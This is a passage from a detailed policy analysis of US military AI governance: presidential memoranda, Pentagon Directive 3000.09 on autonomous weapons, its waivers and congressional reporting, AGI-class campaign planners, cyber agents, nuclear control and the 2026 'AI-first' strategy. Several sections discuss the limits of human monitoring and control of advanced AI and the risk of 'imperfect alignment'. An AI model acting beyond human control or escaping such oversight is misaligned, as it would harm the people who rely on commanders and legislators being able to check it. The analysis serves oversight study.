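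The framework's rules depended on what an agency used AI for, regardless of the system's general ability. A simple face-matching program could be high-impact, while an AGI-class system that drafted routine correspondence might not be. This approach doesn't require agreement on what AGI is, but a system able to do most cognitive work could move between uses faster than an agency could assess them one by one.

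NSPM-11 does not mention AGI either. Its requirements for steerability and controllability would apply to an AGI-class system, and they may matter most there. Both depend on people being able to monitor a system well enough to notice when it goes wrong. That is realistic for a program that labels satellite images, because an analyst can look at the same image. It is much less certain for a system that reasons better than the officer supervising it. The memorandum does not tell agencies what to do with a system they cannot monitor in this way, though the unpublished documents might. Trump also ordered agencies to review their guidance every year as the technology changes. They could add rules for AGI-class systems during those reviews, but the order does not require it.

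## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's most detailed rule on machine autonomy is older than both presidential memoranda. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs how the armed forces design, test, buy and use weapons that can find or attack targets with little human help. It binds the whole department, but a deputy secretary can rewrite or cancel it because it is not written into law.

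The reissued directive is 24 pages long, up from 15 in the original. Hicks added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these changes made the procedure easier to follow without placing major new limits on what the Pentagon could build.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

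Suppose the Army has a drone that can circle for an hour and then dive onto a tank. If a soldier picks a tank on a screen and the drone steers itself into it, the drone is semi-autonomous. It is still semi-autonomous if its software spotted the tank, put it at the top of a list and timed the dive, because the soldier chose the target. If the soldier instead sends the drone to search a valley and attack any tanks it finds, the drone is autonomous.

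A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but it cannot be every tank of a certain model. The soldier therefore can't make the valley search semi-autonomous by "selecting" all the T-72s in advance.

The definitions depend on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. A fairly simple weapon can therefore qualify as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

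Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. They are still autonomous because they don't wait for approval. Analysts often describe semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", supervised ones as having a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons as having a human "out of the loop", though the directive does not use those phrases.

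### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

In a primer on the directive, the Congressional Research Service interprets the requirement for human judgment to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it by hand. News reports often treat the requirement as one for manual control. A commander who studies a valley, concludes that it contains no civilians and launches a drone for twenty minutes may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves the individual attacks. The primer also stresses that U.S. policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

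The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the U.S. government called it a flexible term and said the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. A practical reason is that the crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to react, while a unit hunting for an enemy headquarters may have hours. But the officials who apply the word also decide what it means, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove them wrong.

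The directive also requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or get more input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would matter a great deal if a general-purpose AI model were running the weapon.

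### The two senior reviews

To build and field the drone that searches the valley, the Army needs the usual approvals for a new weapon and the consent of three senior officials at two stages. The first review comes before formal development, which for a major programme starts at a set milestone in the acquisition process. The second comes before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operations and not only for tests or exercises.

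| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators and commanders can exercise it |
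| Limits on attacks | The design keeps them within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor for changes that could cause failures |
| Correction | Test plans exist | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
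| Operators | No separate requirement | They have training, doctrine and clear controls |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The Army sends its requests to the under secretary for policy. A working group supports the reviewers, with staff from the department's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The directive gives no role to a court or any other body outside the department.

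An approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. If the Army later retrained the drone to hunt missile launchers in cities, it would need both reviews again, provided the new version differed "substantially" from the old one. The directive does not define how much change is substantial. A service that is unsure whether a weapon needs review can ask the working group, but the service must raise the question itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who decides that a review is necessary.

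It is hard to tell what effect the reviews have. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the process. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told civil-society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The reviews may have discouraged the services from proposing such weapons, or any approvals may be secret.

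### Exceptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
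- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer might

The two kinds of defensive weapon qualify only if they select equipment, not people, as targets. A sentry gun that chose human intruders by itself would need both reviews.

These weapons are exempt only from senior review and remain subject to the directive's other rules, including those on human judgment and testing. Acquisition rules must also require programme staff to document why a weapon needs no senior review. Under a separate list of exclusions, the directive does not apply at all to mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unexploded ordnance, cyberspace capabilities or systems that are not weapon systems.

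Any other autonomous weapon needs a waiver to skip the reviews. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for one in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent military need, require written reasons or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Paragraph 4.2 of the directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive only the senior reviews and the criteria attached to them. The basic rule on human judgment, the testing requirements and each service's duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply. With a waiver, the Army could field a drone without the three signatures, but it would still have to test the drone and have lawyers review it.

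### What Congress has added

Congress has not enacted the directive, but it has required the Pentagon to report on it in three successive defence policy statutes.

1. Section 251 of the FY24 NDAA requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons.
2. Section 1066 of the FY25 NDAA requires a report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
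3. Section 1061 of the FY26 NDAA requires written notice of every waiver within 30 days. It must give the rationale, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the secretary expects the waiver to last.

Unlike the duties from FY24 and FY25, the third duty is codified, as section 130g of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The enacted text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires an unclassified notice but allows a classified annex. Congress used the same section to add legal reviews to the annual reports.

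With section 130g, the waiver now has most of the features of a full exemption in U.S. environmental law: a rule to waive, a named official who decides, a loosely worded finding and a report to Congress. It lacks only a time limit. The secretary has to estimate a waiver's duration but does not have to tell Congress if it runs longer. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress again whenever it extends a waiver, and to provide regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

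Section 130g also depends on a policy that the Pentagon controls. It applies to waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the department could not avoid it by renumbering the directive. But if the department abolished the senior reviews, nobody would need a waiver and Congress would receive no notices. Section 251 would then require the secretary to explain the change within 30 days of making it, but not to wait for an answer.

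### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, no revised text is public, and no public report indicates that Hegseth has issued one. He may have done so privately, since the notice that section 251 requires goes to congressional committees, which need not publish it.

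Most public statements about the revision came in June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text, however, allows officials to approve weapons that select and attack targets with nobody in the loop. If the official was describing the planned revision, the Pentagon was about to tighten its policy considerably, but it seems more likely that the official was speaking loosely.

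Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would move too fast and wrote to Hegseth to ask what considerations were shaping the update. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy on this technology to be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written the directive so that it could adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

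Horowitz has a point about reliability, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles endangers its own side. But a very reliable weapon can still leave too much of the decision to software, and commanders in a hurry have less reason to resist that. The pressure to allow it will probably grow as the Pentagon sets up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set deadlines for the command on 30 November.

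### The argument over definitions

The order to revise the directive prompted a debate about whether its definitions still work. Just Security published an article that argued for updating them without rewriting them from scratch. According to the article, part of the problem is that what a weapon can do may differ from what it is permitted to do. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to attack.

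The directive requires senior review of a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so the Army could not avoid review by promising to leave the autonomous mode off. The directive is less clear about a drone that has no autonomous mode but could act autonomously after a small software change. The exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function, so developers have some room to argue that such a drone is exempt.

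The article also considers a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not explicitly say whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A sensible reading would be that they may if they can recognise those same tanks, since an operator selected them. If the drones can recognise only the model of tank, they are choosing among whatever tanks of that model are nearby, and the mission has become autonomous.

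The article is too cautious when it suggests that the directive's examples "could" rule out broad categories such as any armoured vehicle, because the glossary expressly excludes general classes of target. The article also takes the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the directive contains no such restriction. It requires reviews for these weapons, and officials can approve them.

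A more ambitious proposal comes from *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs many weapons at once. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

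That would make the directive clearer but might not extend it very far. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms already defines a weapon system to include the related equipment a weapon needs, and software that gives a drone its targets arguably qualifies. The CSIS definition also requires the agent to engage targets, so a system that only gives advice would remain outside it.

### An AGI-class system that plans a campaign

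Suppose an AGI-class system at a regional military headquarters reads all the available intelligence and proposes a six-week air campaign. The plan lists 900 targets, the order in which to strike them, the weapons to use and the expected losses. The system doesn't fire any weapons itself, so whether the directive applies depends on how the plan is used.

| How the plan reaches the weapons | Status under the directive | What applies |
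|---|---|---|
| Staff officers read it and write their own orders | The planner is not a weapon system | Nothing: paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes it |
| The planner sends each target to a weapon operator, who accepts or rejects it | The weapon is semi-autonomous, and the planner is arguably part of it | Human judgment (1.2.a) and testing (section 3), but no senior review (1.2.d(1)) |
| The planner sends targets straight to armed drones, which attack | Planner and drones together are arguably an autonomous weapon system | Human judgment, testing and both senior reviews (1.2.c and section 4) |

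The glossary defines an operator as "a person", so the Air Force could not call the drones in the last row semi-autonomous on the grounds that the planner had selected their targets.

The first row is the most troubling, because the planner could shape the whole war without coming under the directive. Officers would formally choose all 900 targets, but they might not be able to check the reasoning behind them, and the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for approving a recommendation. Even applying the directive might not help, because it aims mainly to prevent "unintended" engagements, in which a weapon hits something that commanders did not mean to attack. If the planner wrongly predicted that the enemy would back down after losing its early-warning radars, and the enemy escalated instead, the strikes would not count as unintended because each would have hit its intended target.

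Current models already do some of this work. NOTUS repeated reports that Anthropic's Claude had helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the U.S. operation against Iran in 2026. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, though NOTUS does not establish that an AI system caused the error. A missile that hits the building its operator selected has worked as the directive requires, even if that building is a school.

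Commanders who use a planner must still obey the law of war, and the White House's requirements for reliable and controllable AI would still apply. But neither requires the planner to go through anything like the directive's two reviews.

### A cyber agent

Suppose U.S. Cyber Command has an AI agent that searches an enemy's networks for weaknesses, decides which systems to attack and attacks them. If the agent were a drone, it would need both senior reviews. But none of the directive applies to it, because paragraph 1.1.b(1) exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

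The exclusion holds even if the agent causes physical damage. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a cyberspace capability as one designed to create an effect "in or through" cyberspace. An agent that opened the gates of a dam would still fit the definition, so the rule on human judgment would not apply to its choice of target.

Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that the exclusion dated from 2012 and that several other policies govern cyber systems, so the department saw no need to add those systems to the directive. Leaving them to other policies is reasonable if those policies deal with autonomy, but outsiders can't easily check this because much of the policy on offensive cyber operations is classified. Biden's rescinded framework required safeguards for one kind of self-rewriting malicious software.

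Federal law gives Congress some oversight of military cyber operations. Section 395 of title 10 requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, and section 396 requires regular notice of the results of legal reviews of cyber weapons. Neither section limits how much an AI agent may decide by itself. An agent that attacked a thousand systems in an hour could finish long before the first notice was due.

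### The weapons provisions in the FY27 defence bill

Some senators want to put much of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the FY27 NDAA on 10 June 2026 that would codify the review process and require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require that:

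- operators can supervise a system, intervene and stop it
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the department tracks failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository

The text also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) links that language to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Republicans on the committee accepted the provisions into the base text of the bill, which otherwise urges the Pentagon to use more autonomous systems.

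These rules are more demanding than the directive, particularly on records, but they have two weaknesses. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work properly, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also does not address the existing waiver, as Basumallik and colleagues noted. If Congress codified the reviews without a waiver clause, it would be unclear whether a deputy secretary could still waive them in an emergency.

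The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update the directive and require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee version. That month the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

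The House Armed Services Committee released what it called the final version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 8 December (Smith (2026), *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The Senate released a version the same day, and the two still differed (Aviation Week (2026), *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*). The House text includes standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels (U.S. House of Representatives (2026), *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Senate committee's broader rules on human judgment are not law, and negotiators may change or drop them before Congress passes an act.

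### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Senate committee's draft would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group in Congress proposed a similar ban in 2023. The draft would not stop planners from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sought to ban in a separate bill.

Existing law is weaker. In section 1638 of the FY25 NDAA, Congress made it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section includes no penalty or enforcement procedure. That principle also concerns what happens after the president decides, so it would not clearly prevent an AI system from advising the president to launch. Biden's framework, which is no longer in effect, also covered steps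 that informed the decision.

Directive 3000.09 has no special rule for nuclear weapons. An autonomous nuclear weapon would need both senior reviews, and the waiver clause does not exclude nuclear weapons. Separate Pentagon rules on nuclear safety and the president's control over nuclear use would still be obstacles to one.

### The understanding with China

In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting.

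Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026), China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention military decisions.

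As Bessent described it, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 one but is much less precise. It has no agreed text, so either government can interpret "involved" as it likes. The Pentagon could keep Directive 3000.09 as it is if launching a drone to search a valley counts as human involvement, but if a person has to approve each attack, the directive allows weapons that the understanding would forbid.

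## The Pentagon's AI principles, strategy and doctrine

The U.S. military has no publicly known unified doctrine for advanced AI. The Joint Chiefs have not released a joint publication on the subject, though a classified one could exist. The closest text from an individual service, an Air Force note from April 2025, does not bind commanders. Besides the directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's public AI policy consists mainly of five ethical principles from 2020, a 2022 plan for applying them, and a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster.

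### How the armed forces make doctrine

Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs responsible for joint doctrine. When someone proposes a new joint publication, the Joint Staff checks whether existing publications leave a gap. A lead organisation then writes drafts, the services and combatant commands comment on them, and the chairman or an officer acting for him approves the final version. The process often takes more than a year. Commanders may depart from the approved publication only in exceptional circumstances, and it prevails over any service publication that conflicts with it.

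The Joint Staff and the services can also issue doctrine notes, which circulate ideas before there is enough agreement or experience to make them authoritative. Officers are not required to follow these notes.

The Pentagon also writes "concepts", which describe how forces might fight in the future, while doctrine describes how to fight with existing forces. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* credits the Joint Warfighting Concept 3.0, issued in August 2023, with starting to prepare the department for advanced AI, but calls for more authoritative joint concepts and doctrine. Scale AI sells AI services to the Pentagon and would gain from faster adoption, but the public record supports its claim that doctrine is lacking.

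### What the services have published

The Air Force is the only service with a public doctrine text devoted to AI. The Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force have published only strategies or plans.

| Publisher | Most relevant public text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs | No joint publication or joint doctrine note devoted to AI is known | – | – |
| Air Force | Doctrine Note 25-1, on AI | 8 April 2025 | Doctrine note, not authoritative |
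| Army | No doctrine publication devoted to AI is known | – | – |
| Navy | Strategy for intelligent autonomous systems | July 2021 | Strategy |
| Marine Corps | AI strategy | July 2024 | Strategy |
| Space Force | Data and AI action plan | March 2025 | Plan for fiscal year 2025 |

All four dated texts are older than the December 2025 law that ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. None is known to contain rules for using an AGI-class system.

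In June 2026, the web page for the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) still listed April 2025 as the latest publication date. The page also offers a podcast in which an AI discusses the note. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how Army writers at Fort Leavenworth use generative AI to prepare doctrine publications faster. Readers could easily mistake a headline about that project for news that the Army has written doctrine about AI.

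Existing doctrine still applies when a staff uses AI. Joint publications on planning and targeting describe how a headquarters sets objectives, chooses and vets targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the results. Officers using the AGI-class campaign planner from the earlier example would still have to follow those steps.

But those publications assume that a human staff does the thinking. They would give the officers no guidance on how long to spend checking the system's reasoning, what to do if a second model recommended a different campaign, or who could order the headquarters to stop using the planner. Air Force and Navy officers at the same headquarters might have learned different answers from their own services, and joint doctrine exists to prevent such disagreements.

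There is a reasonable case for waiting to write doctrine on AGI. Doctrine is supposed to record what works, and nobody has much experience running a campaign with an AGI-class planner. A publication about particular models would also go out of date quickly, possibly before the chairman approved it. The case for waiting is weaker on questions such as who checks a plan and who can switch the planner off, because the answers need not change with every new model.

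### The principles of 2020 and the plan of 2022

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its data sources, design and documentation are open to audit.
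- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers test it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

These principles suit a program that looks for ships in satellite images, but they are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A model that can draft both budgets and battle plans has no well-defined use to test it for, and the uses of an AGI-class system would be even less defined. Traceability is also difficult when a supplier keeps its methods secret. The Air Force told federal auditors that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

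In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities, called the Responsible AI tenets, for putting them into practice. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the work into 64 tasks and assigned them to offices across the department. Officials expected this to speed up adoption of AI, because people hesitate to use tools they do not trust.

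The principles still appear to be in force. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as the basis of the department's current approach. Hegseth has not publicly revoked them, but his January memo does not mention them and orders the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The principle on bias may be the most at risk, since Hegseth objected in the memo to diversity policies and "social ideology".

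Section 1533 of the FY26 NDAA requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must cover compliance with ethical principles, among other things. That requirement may not protect the 2020 wording, because if a secretary rewrote the principles, the department could presumably assess its models against the new ones.

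### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed his AI strategy, a memo to senior leaders and commanders, on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he directs the department to become an "AI-first" force. The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who must show progress every month. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memo does not mention AGI, and it has a classified annex.

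Hegseth also ordered the chief AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

The memo comes closest to ordering new doctrine in a passage on "AI-native warfighting". Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an official to develop AI systems together with new warfighting concepts. Hegseth told the department to make AI a larger part of its planning and its tactics, techniques and procedures (the detailed methods that units use). A Joint Staff official must monitor the services' concepts and report to Hegseth every quarter. The memo does not ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for a joint publication.

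### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth argues that the military should adopt AI quickly because commercial models improve so fast that a force using last year's model is already behind. He adds that units learn to fight with AI mainly by using it, so a delay deprives them of experience as well as better software. Adversaries are doing the same, and he expects the race to continue for the foreseeable future. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

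The memo does not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth may have been accepting that some military AI would not do quite what its users want. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices. The sentence comes in a paragraph about measuring how fast the department works, so he may have meant that projects should go ahead before every office agrees. The first reading is more natural in a document about AI models, but both are possible.

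Basumallik and colleagues objected that the memo seems to value speed above everything else, whereas Congress asked for a balance. In section 1513 of the FY26 NDAA, Congress told the department to develop security standards for AI and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risks such as tampering by an adversary. An official who has already accepted Hegseth's conclusion might treat that analysis as a formality.

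The timetables also conflict. Under section 1533, the framework for assessing models is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. By then, a unit that receives each new model within 30 days of its release could have used and discarded several. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so Congress may hear little about a very powerful model used by a small planning staff.

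A different objection comes from the department's own 2022 plan, in which testing and oversight were expected to make adoption faster. If that is right, much of the trade-off that Hegseth described does not exist, because a squadron that distrusts its software will leave it switched off. GAO likewise writes that responsible development lets troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

Hegseth's conclusion is most plausible for office work, where a clerk can spot and correct a mistake in a travel form. Mistakes by a system that recommends targets can kill people and may be hard to see beforehand. The memo gives no estimate of either kind of risk and applies the same conclusion to every use of AI. The comparison would be even harder for an AGI-class system, since both the military advantage and the damage from misalignment could be much larger.

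In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano interpret the drive to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on military networks as a change in who has the authority to make decisions. If they are right, the argument for doctrine is stronger, because armed forces normally use doctrine to settle who decides what.

### The new meaning of "Responsible AI"

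Hegseth kept the term "Responsible AI" but changed its emphasis. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models with usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The chief AI office had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and procurement officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centred on the "any lawful use" requirement.

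In 2020 the department used "responsible" to describe duties it placed on its own staff, while most of the demands in this part of the memo fall on suppliers. The two meanings are compatible, since a department can insist on unrestricted models and still test them carefully, but the memo has much more on removing restrictions than on testing.

### A board that can waive requirements

In the memo, Hegseth also told the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". His list of possible barriers includes testing and certification, security approvals for software, contracting, and rules on sharing data.

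Most of the Pentagon's AI rules are not set by statute, including the 2020 principles and the directive on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews, and the memo leaves unclear whether the board can bypass that limit or excuse a weapon from testing. If the board did either, the department might argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and that section 130g of title 10 did not require notice to Congress. The argument would be weak for the senior reviews, but no court or published guidance has settled it.

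The board's power has fewer safeguards than the waivers in Biden's rescinded framework. The memo does not require a written finding, an expiry date or a report to the White House or Congress, and no list of the board's decisions is publicly known. The board cannot override statutes, so legislators have a practical reason to codify any safeguard they want to keep.

Michael also supervises the office responsible for AI safeguards. Its head, the chief AI officer, reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when Hegseth's department moved the office under the research and engineering branch. As under secretary for that branch, Michael is now in charge both of removing barriers to AI and of the staff who decide which barriers are needed.

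### What the auditors found

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine how the department was carrying out its responsible-AI guidance. The auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026. Between June and August 2025 they surveyed ten parts of the department: the five services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

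EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the answers. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks. However, nine of the ten had created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

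GAO warned that ten selected projects cannot show how common these problems are. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. The survey also came before Hegseth's strategy, so it does not show how the strategy has affected oversight.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which has coordinated the Pentagon's responsible AI work since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in the chief AI office blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Bot Mutiny reported that during the gap the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other parts of the department while it built its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that defines its role or how often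 it should meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

The gap began before President Trump returned to office, so Hegseth's preference for speed can't be the original cause. Biden's officials wrote a detailed plan, then let the body that coordinated it stop meeting.

Understaffing has been a longer-lasting problem. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions in the chief AI office, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

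GAO recommended that the chief AI office write a charter for the council and address the shortage of staff. The department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by late October, and GAO has no power to enforce them. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI staffing and coordination, which were still open in May 2026. In a separate evaluation of the chief AI office, the Department of War Office of Inspector General found that the department needed to act on AI strategy and policy to govern the technology effectively.

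### GenAI.mil

The department has moved much faster in giving its people AI models. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, though the number who use it regularly may be much lower. The site started with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join them, but the contract dispute ended that plan.

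The department has approved all three products for sensitive unclassified information. Hegseth's strategy calls for models at every classification level, so GenAI.mil meets only part of that goal. ChatGPT's military version is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon has also mandated the use of GenAI.mil and created a task force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, to spread its use. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the task force has placed technical experts in operational units and is already changing how the 82nd Airborne Division works.

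Using AI to draft reports to Congress bears directly on how Congress oversees the military. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying that AI could draft a report in five hours instead of 200. Another official had already asked a short-staffed team to produce one with GenAI.mil. AI is appealing for this work because the number of reports that Congress requires from the department grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

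But Congress learns about matters such as waivers for autonomous weapons from these reports. An AI draft does no harm if knowledgeable staff check it against the records. If they don't, a committee could receive a fluent account of a weapons programme and have little way to tell that no official had examined the account closely.

The department had three people in its central Responsible AI posts two months after opening a platform meant for 3 million people. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the services have their own staff for this work and most chatbot questions are harmless. But the department has required people to use AI without publishing doctrine on when a commander should rely on it.

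### Autonomous Warfare Command

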